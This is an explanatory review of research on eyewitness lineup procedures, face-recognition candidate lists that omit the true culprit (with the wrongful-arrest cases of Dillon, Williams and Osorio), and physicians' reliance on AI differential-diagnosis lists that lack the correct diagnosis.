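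Under other rules, sequential lineups can increase choosing instead of reducing it. In the experiments by Winter and colleagues, witnesses could say yes to several faces, and the last yes counted. The estimated probability of guessing was about 0.75, compared with roughly 0.5 when the faces appeared together. A witness asked about six faces separately has six chances to say yes, so showing options one at a time does not by itself make people stricter.

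### Asking who is closest, then whether it is the culprit

The elimination lineup, which Pozzulo and Lindsay developed for children in 1999, splits the decision into two steps. The witness first picks the face most like the culprit's. The officer then removes the other faces and asks the witness to compare the remaining one with their memory of the culprit and say whether it is the same person. Relative judgment is harmless in the first step because picking the closest face doesn't count as an identification.

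*Simultaneous, Sequential, Elimination, and Wildcard* (Pozzulo, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared four lineup procedures in a study of 269 university students. The students watched a one-minute video of a man stealing a bag and saw a lineup about 25 minutes later. The researchers told all of them that the culprit might be absent. They tested the sequential group after the others instead of assigning students to it at random.

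| Procedure | Culprit present: right choice | Culprit present: filler | Culprit present: miss | Culprit absent: correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 66% | 14% | 20% | 46% |
| One at a time | 38% | 19% | 44% | 59% |
| Elimination | 46% | 9% | 46% | 77% |
| Wildcard | 63% | 26% | 11% | 51% |

The elimination lineup produced by far the most correct rejections. Pozzulo and colleagues describe correct identifications as comparable across the four procedures because the differences just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). With about 35 people in each cell, that is weak evidence of equality, and a fall from 66% to 46% would matter a great deal to the police. In the signal detection model, a stricter criterion alone would raise correct rejections from 46% to 77% while lowering correct identifications from 66% to about 52%. The observed rate of correct identifications,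 46%, is lower than the model predicts by about two witnesses, so these results don't suggest better discrimination.

Many correct identifications were lost at the second question. When the culprit was present, 28 of the 35 witnesses chose him as the closest match, but only 16 of those 28 then said that he was the culprit. Pozzulo and colleagues suggest that adults may take a second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. When the culprit was absent, the second question prevented many mistaken identifications. One filler looked so much like the culprit that 20 of 35 witnesses chose him as the closest match, but only two then identified him as the culprit. When witnesses saw all six faces together and had only one decision to make, about nine picked him.

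Pozzulo and colleagues also propose using the witness's first answer as evidence. 80% of witnesses chose a guilty suspect as the closest match, and about 17% would choose an innocent suspect in a fair lineup, so being chosen first multiplies the odds of guilt by 4.8. That ratio depends heavily on the innocent suspect being no more than an average match, and it would have been only 1.4 if the suspect had been the lookalike, whom 57% chose.

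Several experiments with photographs found that the elimination lineup reduced children's false selections without significantly reducing their correct ones. Results with video lineups, which the British police use, are less encouraging. *The Mystery Man Can Help Reduce False Identification for Child Witnesses* (Havard and Memon, 2013) cites one team that found the procedure helped adults but not children, and another that found it lowered children's correct identifications without reducing their false ones.

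### Giving the witness a silhouette to point to

Children older than about five identify a culprit who is present roughly as well as adults do, but they reject culprit-absent lineups much less often. One explanation is that rejecting a lineup requires children to tell an adult no, while picking a face lets them give a positive answer. Zajac and Karageorge (2009), in *The wildcard*, tried to make the two responses alike by adding a photograph of a silhouette with a question mark. They tested 159 children aged 8 to 11, who had briefly seen a stranger at a staged event a day or two earlier. Some were asked to tell the experimenter if the stranger was absent, and others to point to the silhouette. The silhouette raised correct rejections from 46% to 71% and did not affect accuracy when the stranger was present.

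Karageorge and Zajac repeated the test in 2011 with children aged 5 to 11 who had watched a man slide down a pole at a fire station. According to the counts in Menne and colleagues, correct rejections rose from 30% without the silhouette to 84% with it. Correct identifications (68% and 65%) and misses (17% and 15%) barely changed. The researchers deliberately chose an innocent suspect who resembled the man. About 25 of 54 children picked this suspect without the silhouette, and only 2 of 49 did with it.

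Havard and Memon adapted the idea to video. They showed 268 children in Aberdeen a film of a theft and, a day or two later, a lineup of nine moving faces, one at a time. For half the children, the fifth was a "mystery man", a silhouette that turned its head like the others. All the children answered aloud, so with the silhouette, rejecting the lineup meant saying a number, just as picking a face did. Correct rejections rose from 25% without the silhouette to 59% with it, and correct identifications went from 54% to 60%. A stricter criterion for picking a face cannot easily explain these results, because it should have reduced correct identifications.

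In *Improving children's performance on photographic line‐ups*, Zajac and Jack (2016) gave 237 children one of three cards or no card. One card had a silhouette that could have been the person they had seen, another had a silhouette that could not, and the third had only a question mark. All three gave the child something to point to, so if the social explanation were right, all three should have helped. However, only the plausible silhouette increased correct rejections. It may work partly as a decoy, with children treating it as one more candidate and picking it instead of a lookalike, although children who recognize the right person mostly ignore it.

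Adults seem to gain little from the wildcard. In the comparison by Pozzulo and colleagues, it raised correct rejections only from 46% to 51%, and correct identifications were about the same. In Kaesler and colleagues' experiment, adults could reject a simultaneous lineup by choosing a black silhouette, but 57% of those who saw a culprit-absent lineup still picked a face.

### Practicing on a lineup without the Queen

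Older adults also have trouble rejecting lineups. Wilcock and Bull showed 100 of them a video of two men breaking into a house. Thirty minutes later, half of the participants looked at six color photographs of famous women and tried to find the Queen of England, who was not among them. All of them rejected this practice lineup. The experimenters then reminded them that real lineups may not include the culprit and that even the police make mistakes. Finally, all 100 participants saw two real lineups, one with a burglar and one without.

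In Menne and colleagues' counts, correct rejections rose from 14% without practice to 72% with it. Correct identifications rose from 40% to 48%, and misses fell from 20% to 10%, whereas a stricter criterion would have increased misses. These results come from one small experiment. The practice group also received an extra warning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the practice itself.

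Similar exercises have had mixed results with children. Havard and Memon describe one experiment in which children aged 3 to 7 first looked for their own mother in a lineup that did not include her, and then made fewer false selections. Two other experiments found no benefit, and a fourth found a benefit only when all the faces appeared together.

The biggest improvements came in groups that rarely rejected lineups to begin with. Some of these children and older adults may have realized that nobody fit but picked a face because they thought they were supposed to. If so, a silhouette or a practice round could improve their answers without improving their memory. Adults in most experiments already reject about half of culprit-absent lineups, so there would be fewer errors of this kind to correct.

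### Better discrimination or a stricter criterion?

Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015), in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup*, argue that the field misjudged four main reforms: the warning, sequential presentation, fillers who resemble the suspect more closely, and fillers chosen to match the witness's description. In the first study of each, the reform raised d′ by an average of 0.81. Across all the studies up to 2011, the average change was −0.02. They attribute the misjudgment to unusually good early results and to researchers focusing on protecting innocent suspects while paying little attention to lost identifications of guilty ones. Studies showing a clear benefit from sequential lineups were also more likely to be published.

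They also blame the standard measure, which divides the rate of correct identifications by the rate at which witnesses pick an innocent suspect. In one of their examples, witnesses with a lenient criterion identify 63% of guilty suspects and 15% of innocent ones, a ratio of 4.2. With a strict criterion, the same witnesses identify 37% and 2%, a ratio of 18.5. The ratio more than quadruples even though the witnesses are no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Counting errors also exaggerated the benefit of sequential lineups. A 2011 review reported that these lineups reduced false identifications by 22 percentage points and correct ones by only 8, but the 22 points included picks of fillers. Gronlund and colleagues put the reduction for innocent suspects at 4 points.

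Wells, Steblay and Dysart reply that the lost identifications were mostly lucky guesses and shouldn't count as a loss. Kaesler and colleagues' data allow a rough check. When the culprit was present, witnesses chose one of the five fillers 15% of the time in simultaneous lineups and 16% of the time in sequential ones. If guesses are spread evenly over the faces, luck accounts for about 3 points of the correct identifications in either procedure, which can't explain a fall of 13 points.

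Wells also defends the ratio because it shows how far an identification can be trusted. Courts can reasonably care about this, but the police can get a similar benefit by discounting hesitant picks. Ignoring every pick made with confidence of 50 or less in Kaesler and colleagues' simultaneous lineups would have kept correct identifications from 63% of witnesses and avoided false selections by 60% of witnesses. The figures for the sequential lineups were 58% and 57%. There is still an argument for discouraging weak picks at the outset, because a witness who hesitantly picks an innocent person may be certain by the time of the trial.

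Expert opinion has shifted with the evidence. In a 2001 survey of 64 experts, a large majority agreed that witnesses are more likely to make a mistaken relative judgment when they see all the faces together. In *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2024), Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues surveyed 76 scientists and found them divided over whether sequential or simultaneous lineups are better.

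## Face-recognition candidate lists without the person sought

Detectives need a suspect before they can run a lineup, and face-recognition software can supply one. It produces a shortlist, which an officer or examiner usually reviews before any witness sees a photograph. Unlike a lineup, the shortlist has no fillers, who are people known to be innocent, so anyone an officer picks from it can become a suspect.

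### How a search fills the list

A one-to-many search starts with a probe photograph of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It compares this template with the template of every photograph in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then shows the highest-scoring faces, in order of score, as a candidate list.

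Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, describe two settings that determine who appears on the list: the maximum number of candidates and a threshold that a face must reach to be included. The list can be empty only if there is a threshold. Without one, it is always full. If the maximum is eight, the software returns and ranks the eight most similar faces even when the person sought isn't in the database.

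Florida's shared police database, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driver's license photographs, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a wrongful-arrest suit. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains closer lookalikes. In the signal detection model, where the average wrong face has a match strength of 0, the strongest match typically reaches about 3.2 among 1,000 wrong faces, 4.8 among a million, and 5.5 among 38.5 million.

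The wrong faces further down the list score nearly as high. In a database of a million, the eighth-strongest scores about 4.3 and the fiftieth about 3.9. If the right photograph scores 5 on average, it would outrank every wrong face about 95% of the time in a database of 1,000, but only about 55% of the time in a database of a million. These figures only illustrate the effect of database size, because real similarity scores don't follow a bell curve exactly.

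A threshold has to become stricter as the database grows. If each wrong face has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, a search of a million photographs has a 63% chance of returning at least one wrong face when the person sought is absent. A search of 38.5 million would return about 38 wrong faces on average. The 63% is a false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people outside the database that still return somebody. Raising the threshold lowers this rate, but it also makes the software miss more people who are in the database.

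Blurry or dark photographs make it harder to choose a threshold. Cuellar and colleagues ran searches with computer-generated faces, about half of which had no match in the database. At a fixed threshold, false positives were most common when the probe was clear. Degrading the probe generally reduced false positives and increased misses, probably because a badly degraded face doesn't closely resemble anybody's. Other researchers, using different databases and thresholds, have found that blur increases false positives. Poor image quality can't reduce the number of wrong faces on a list of fixed length, because the software fills every place, however low the scores.

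Better software may not make these lists easier to judge either. Cuellar and colleagues cite research suggesting that newer algorithms return more plausible wrong faces than older ones did.

### Passport officers and lists of eight

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists from the kind of software that Australian passport officers use to catch applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software searched a database of more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight faces most similar to each probe photograph. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the person in the probe. The other lists showed only other people. Participants had to pick the matching face or say that the person was absent.

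In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They were right 45% of the time when the probe showed an adult, 41% when it showed an adolescent and 39% when it showed a child. The older photographs were on average nearly ten years old for adults and about six for adolescents and children.

The second experiment compared three groups, with a limit of 18 seconds per list. Untrained people were right on 47.6% of lists. Passport officers who review such lists at work, averaging 60 checks a day, did no better, at 48.1%. They had been in the job for between two months and 26 years, and the longer-serving officers were no more accurate. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, were right on 69.1%.

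Anyone who rejected every list would have scored 50%. The untrained people and the ordinary reviewers found some of the right faces, but they made so many false selections that they scored slightly below 50%.

Examiners made false selections from all-wrong lists about 25 percentage points less often than the other groups. When the right face was present, they chose it about 18 points more often and chose a wrong face about 20 points less often. They wrongly rejected the whole list just as often as the other groups. If they had only been less willing to choose a face, they would have made this mistake more often, so they seem to have been better at telling faces apart. White and colleagues suggest that examiners are expert at noticing differences between similar faces. The experiment included only seven examiners and can't show whether their skill came from training, natural ability or self-selection.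 Individual scores across the professional groups ranged from 20% to 85%.

White and colleagues attribute the difficulty of these lists to the search itself, because software with a million faces to choose from finds much better lookalikes than a researcher can. In an older study by Bruce and colleagues, people made errors on 30% of ten-face lists, but those photographs were taken on the same day, and humans had chosen the wrong faces from a much smaller collection. Aging between photographs can explain some of the difference when the right person is on the list, but not why people so often chose someone from the software's lists when that person was absent.

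An unexpected result supports this explanation. Participants were slightly less accurate, and chose more wrong faces, when the person in the probe was white (48.1% accuracy) than when they were not (52.3%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white lookalikes to draw on. White and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they offer the explanation only as a possibility.

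Real passport lists almost never contain a match, because by one estimate only about 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent. If officers wrongly picked someone from half of the lists without a match, 400 applications would produce about 200 false selections and at most one correct one. Officers presumably become much more reluctant to pick anyone when matches are so rare. That would reduce false selections, but it could also make them miss the few real matches. In experiments on checking photo ID, people overlooked impostors more often when impostors were rare.

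Benchmarks of the software alone don't capture most of this problem. In a US government test on 1.6 million mug shots, the program that White and colleagues used had put the right person in its top eight about 90% of the time. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the database, and it doesn't measure whether users then picked the right person from the list.

### Scores, criminal records and rank

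Many face-search systems show information alongside the faces, such as each candidate's similarity score, criminal history or other personal details. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how such information affects people's choices when none of the candidates is the person sought. They recruited American adults online, gave them two simulated searches and analyzed the answers of 149, leaving out seven who had guessed the purpose of the study. Each search included a surveillance image from a real investigation and photographs, found online, of three similar-looking people. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect and then picked one or answered "none of them".

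On the first task, 74% picked someone, and on the second, 57% did. The candidates weren't very good lookalikes. In a pilot study, students had given them average similarity ratings of 2.7 to 3.7 out of 7.

The first task randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three faces. The second randomly described one man as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison when this crime occurred and one as having served in the Coast Guard.

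| Random label | Average similarity rating (out of 7) | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A higher score made a face seem more similar, but it didn't make people more likely to pick that face. With only 110 picks, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Criminal histories changed the similarity ratings only slightly, and the overall effect on ratings narrowly missed statistical significance, but people picked the man with similar past crimes about twice as often as either of the others. Twenty-two people picked the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed the prison record but not the date.

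These results don't show that police can safely display scores and need only hide criminal records. The faces in the first task were all white and those in the second were all Black, while most participants were white, so race may explain part of the difference. All three scores were fairly high. There was no version without scores, so nobody knows whether seeing them made people more willing to pick someone. None of the lists contained the right person, so the experiment can't show how hiding information would affect misses.

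These participants were not professional examiners, but many real users also have little training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report finding that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Irrelevant information can also sway professionals. In an experiment Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

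Fingerprint searches provide the best evidence on how a candidate's rank affects examiners. As in face searches, software returns a ranked list of the most similar prints. Dror and colleagues (2012) randomly shuffled the prints on such lists before giving them to working examiners. According to Stewart and Kukucka's summary, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it matched. Because the order was random, the prints themselves can't explain this.

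Relying on rank is reasonable if the software usually puts the right print first. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that examiners may start to skip the lower candidates if 95% of matches are at the top. If every candidate is wrong, this habit draws their attention to the most similar one. The Dutch national police, whose system the paper describes, were therefore considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, although Gibb and Riemen say this needs more research. Shuffling discards useful information, so examiners might take longer and miss the right print more often when it is on the list.

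The Dutch system already hides candidates' names. If the first search finds no match, examiners mark up the print again and repeat the search. If that also fails, another examiner tries. If every search fails, the system automatically reports that it recognized nobody. Each new search can find a matching print that the earlier ones missed, but it also gives an examiner another list from which to choose wrongly. To guard against this, two more examiners check any proposed match without knowing what the others concluded.

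Stewart and Kukucka suggest a compromise for face searches, where examiners first record a decision without seeing the scores. They can then look at the scores and revise the decision, but must document any change. The scores could still influence examiners, but the record would show when they had. Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding known-innocent faces to the list.

Stewart and Kukucka cite a finding by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) that people are less accurate when face-recognition lists are longer. Some police systems return dozens or even hundreds of candidates. Large databases contain many lookalikes, so cutting a list from fifty faces to eight removes dozens of plausible wrong answers, but it also removes the right person if the software ranks that person ninth or lower. The best length therefore depends on how quickly the chance of finding the right person falls with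 rank, which varies with the software and the quality of the photograph.

### From a search result to an arrest

Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida shows how later steps can hide that a suspect came from a list. The details below are allegations from the complaint the ACLU filed on his behalf.

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was turned away from the camera and partly in shadow. The lead investigator searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender registry without finding a suspect. The manager told him the man was a regular customer.

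The investigator sent images of the man to nearby agencies. On December 15, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a face-recognition program had found a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. When the investigator called him that afternoon, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose.

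The manager had been busy on the night of the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. In January, another officer showed her six photographs one at a time, and then all six together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, a search of license plate records found no sign of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

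The investigation then stopped for six months. The investigator applied for an arrest warrant at the end of July, citing the 93% match and the manager's identification. He left out the license plate search, Dillon's denial and the manager's statement that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, 2024. Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. CBS News called the software's match the key evidence that police used against Dillon's alibi (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, 2026).

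The complaint says that Dillon was on a list of possible matches, but not how long the list was or where he ranked. It alleges that the sergeant did not disclose the number of candidates or the other scores, and that there is no indication the investigator asked. The next candidate might have scored 92 or 60. There is also no indication of whether the real culprit was in the database.

The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that the two photographs showed the same person. It meant very little unless the investigator knew how often searches for people outside the database return someone who scores 93 or more. A 93 is weak evidence if half of such searches return one, but strong evidence if only one in a thousand does.

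The manager's confident first identification would have been good evidence in a fair lineup, but this lineup was probably biased against Dillon. The software had selected him because he looked like the man in the footage, while the police had presumably chosen the fillers to look like Dillon. He was therefore likely to be the closest match in the lineup even though he was innocent. In the six-person model with a criterion of 1.5, an innocent suspect whose average match strength is one standard deviation above the fillers' has about a 27% chance of being picked, compared with 5.7% in a fair lineup.

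The usual test for a biased lineup might not detect this problem, because it relies on a written description. All six faces may fit "a white man in his fifties" equally well, even if one looks much more like the culprit.

According to the complaint, 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States followed incorrect face-recognition results. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photographs. These cases can't show how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many mistakes remain undiscovered.

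Detroit changed its rules after one of these cases. In 2020, its police arrested Robert Williams for a store theft and held him for about thirty hours. Before the arrest, a face-recognition search had matched the thief to a photograph from Williams's expired driver's license. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his case, a detective then put Williams's current license photograph in a six-person lineup and had the lineup shown to a security consultant for the store.

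Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police can't arrest anyone solely because of a search result or a photo lineup that directly follows one. According to the ACLU of Michigan, they must also have independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before running such a lineup, and they can't use the photograph that the software found or tell the witness about the search. Using a different photograph removes one source of bias, but the suspect still looks like the culprit. Requiring independent evidence is the more useful safeguard, because facts such as a phone's location don't depend on anyone's appearance.

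Detroit police now run far fewer face-recognition searches, and a smaller share of them produce a possible match. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that 60% of 115 requests in 2020 produced one. In a recent year, after the settlement, one of nine searches did. Examiners may have become more willing to reject a whole list, or the photographs may have been worse, but nine searches are too few to tell.

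### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let another wrongful-arrest suit proceed. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 after someone tried to cash a fraudulent check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank.

Osorio's case is unusual because there is some public information about the other candidate. The newsletter article *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the detective searched with an image from the bank's camera. The software returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a Facebook profile of a different man. At least one of the two results had to be wrong. Even if one of them had certainly been the culprit, the detective would have needed a reason to choose Osorio, and the lawsuit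 doesn't give one. The newsletter doesn't report the two men's scores or say whether the software also returned other people.

Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters. He also found that qualified immunity, which often shields officials from lawsuits, does not protect the detective at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing. The judge was deciding only whether the suit could continue, and courts assume at that stage that a plaintiff's factual claims are true.

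In the ruling, Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that the court that issued the warrant would have refused it if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. ID Tech does not report any requirement that police disclose the entire candidate list, but a full picture of this search would presumably include the other man.

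## AI lists of possible diagnoses that omit the right one

A differential diagnosis is a list of illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. For sudden severe chest pain, it might include a heart attack, a tear in the aorta and a blood clot in the lung. The physician then asks questions and orders tests to narrow it down. Physicians have always made these lists themselves, but software can now produce one from the patient's description, sometimes before the physician sees the patient.

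Unlike a witness who rejects a lineup, a physician who rejects a list of diagnoses can supply the missing answer by writing it in. This is harder than saying "none of these", because the physician has to think of the right illness as well as doubt the ones on the list. A physician who correctly rejects the list may still write in a wrong diagnosis.

Physicians sometimes go outside the AI's list. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time and something else the other 15.8%. Nobody independently established the true diagnoses, so these figures don't show how often clinicians were right in either case.

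### An experiment with half the answers missing

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of AI lists that omit the right diagnosis, reported in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. At a Japanese university hospital, 22 physicians read the same 16 case histories, based on real patients who had answered an AI system's questions about their symptoms. The system had also listed ten possible diagnoses for each patient. The researchers picked eight cases in which the list included the right diagnosis and eight in which it didn't. Only a randomly chosen half of the physicians saw the lists. Every physician had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

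When the list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right 30.7% of the time, compared with 38.6% for those who didn't. When the list included the right diagnosis, the figures were 84.1% and 72.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the apparent harm of 8 points could easily be chance. Each percentage comes from 88 answers by 11 physicians, and the experiment was only large enough to detect a change of about 15 points in overall accuracy.

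Accuracy among physicians with lists fell from 84.1% to 30.7% when the right diagnosis was missing. Physicians without lists also did much worse on those cases. The patients whom the software misdiagnosed were harder for everyone to diagnose, so the lists alone don't explain the drop.

If the estimates are roughly right, a list raises accuracy by about 11 points when it includes the correct diagnosis and lowers it by about 8 when it doesn't. Lists would then improve average accuracy only if more than about 40% of them included the correct diagnosis. In the experiment, 50% did by design, and overall accuracy was almost the same with lists (57.4%) as without (56.3%).

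Kawamura, Harada and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, studied real patients whose outpatient visit led to an unplanned hospital stay within two weeks. The AI's ten diagnoses omitted the final diagnosis for 69 of 138 patients, so coverage was also 50%. Physicians had made diagnostic errors with 11 of those 69 patients (15.9%) and 5 of the other 69 (7.2%), but again the difference was not significant.

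The physician's first diagnosis was on the AI's list in only three of those 11 errors, so most were not false selections. In three others, the physician had diagnosed an upper respiratory infection, which the AI hadn't suggested. A better list might still have helped these patients.

### Commission and omission errors

Researchers who study diagnostic software distinguish omission errors (failing to accept a correct suggestion) from commission errors (accepting an incorrect one). Harada and colleagues counted an omission error when the right diagnosis was on the AI's list but the physician didn't write it down. They counted a commission error only when every diagnosis the physician wrote down was a wrong one from the list.

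Physicians who saw the lists made omission errors in 14 of 88 answers (15.9%) and commission errors in 26 of 176 (14.8%). The commission error rate covers all the lists, including those with the right diagnosis. At most 14 of the 26 commission errors could have come from lists that included the right diagnosis, so the rate on all-wrong lists alone must have been between 14% and 30%.

These physicians gave 61 wrong answers when the list omitted the correct diagnosis. At most 26 of those answers came entirely from the list, so in at least 35 the physician wrote in something else and was still wrong. Nobody left an answer blank, although a physician in a real clinic could have said the diagnosis was uncertain and ordered more tests.

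In a follow-up analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) measured how much the AI's lists changed the diagnoses physicians wrote. They compared each written diagnosis with the AI's list for that case, whether or not the physician had seen it. When physicians saw the list, 70.2% of their diagnoses matched it, compared with 55.1% when they didn't. Less experienced physicians seemed to shift more toward the list.

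| Experience | Commission errors | Diagnoses matching the list: list shown | Diagnoses matching the list: list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 25.0% | 79.3% | 52.5% |
| Residents | 12.5% | 69.9% | 54.6% |
| Attending physicians | 9.4% | 63.7% | 56.4% |

Only three interns, four residents and four attending physicians saw the lists, so one unusually trusting intern could have changed the pattern. Omission errors were not associated with experience. Physicians who said they trusted the AI made more commission errors (19.8% versus 8.8%), but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for sex and experience.

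When every diagnosis on the list was wrong, 56.1% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the list matched one on it, compared with 39.9% from physicians who didn't see it. So physicians often think of the same wrong illnesses as the software on their own. Seeing the list raised matches by 16 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only about 8, probably because many of the diagnoses it replaced were also wrong.

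### Wrong suggestions from language models

The Japanese system was an older kind of diagnostic software. Several newer experiments use large language models, but few test lists that omit the correct diagnosis.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI help, and the other three each saw a different form of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. The list raised it by 2.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

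Radiologists seemed most willing to follow wrong advice when it came in a list. When both GPT-4's leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 80% of answers in the list group matched that diagnosis, compared with about 31% in the single-diagnosis group and 30% in the reasoning group. A list counted as wrong if its first diagnosis was wrong, which happened in seven of the 20 cases. In three of those, the right diagnosis was further down, so only four lists omitted it. Spitzer and colleagues report consistent results when they considered all five items.

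The researchers suggest that a list of five illnesses looks complete, which discourages physicians from thinking of a sixth. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The reasoning format offered only one diagnosis and gave a longer argument for it, and GPT-4 made its mistakes on partly different cases in each format. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the list group did about as well as the reasoning group (96% and 94%). The scores are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of these cases, so the comparison reveals little about lists that omit the right diagnosis.

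In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses that changed as the physician talked with a patient. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. A separate AI system produced a list in every consultation, but the physicians saw it in only 140, chosen at random. The physicians' top three diagnoses included a right one in 75% of those 140 consultations and 65% of the others.

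The system's main suggestions were wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see them. The physician's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of the 51 (57%). When the suggestions were wrong but hidden, it matched in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the rates are close to the 56% and 40% from Japan. The two studies counted matches differently, so the agreement is partly luck, but both suggest that seeing a wrong diagnosis leads some physicians to choose it when they would otherwise have thought of something else. The cases were deliberately difficult, and one of the three authors works for the company that makes the system.

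Studies without such a comparison can greatly overstate an AI's influence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with and without a single AI prediction, not a list. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. Without the unaided diagnoses, all 93 could have been counted as deference to bad advice, a rate of 78%.

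The effect of AI errors on physicians is easier to measure when researchers insert the errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

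If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. But the comparison group had error-free AI advice, so some of the gap reflects the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Separating the two would have required a group without AI. The trial also tested faulty recommendations in general, not lists that lacked the right diagnosis. Use was voluntary, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the training didn't prevent the harm.

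### Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the list

One proposed remedy is for physicians to write down their own diagnoses before they see the AI's. Most of the residents and attending physicians in the Japanese experiment said they had worked this way without being told to, while most of the interns had looked at the list early. The interns also had a higher rate of commission errors, but they knew less medicine, so this comparison can't establish that the order mattered.

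Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarizes a 2026 experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with AI help. Even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. Participants saw one suggestion at a time, not a list.

Physicians who commit to an answer first can still be misled by a wrong AI answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's single answer with citations. The physicians could keep or change their own answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their right answer only 64.6% of the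 time. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who already doubted their own answers may have been more easily convinced that a citation supported the model.

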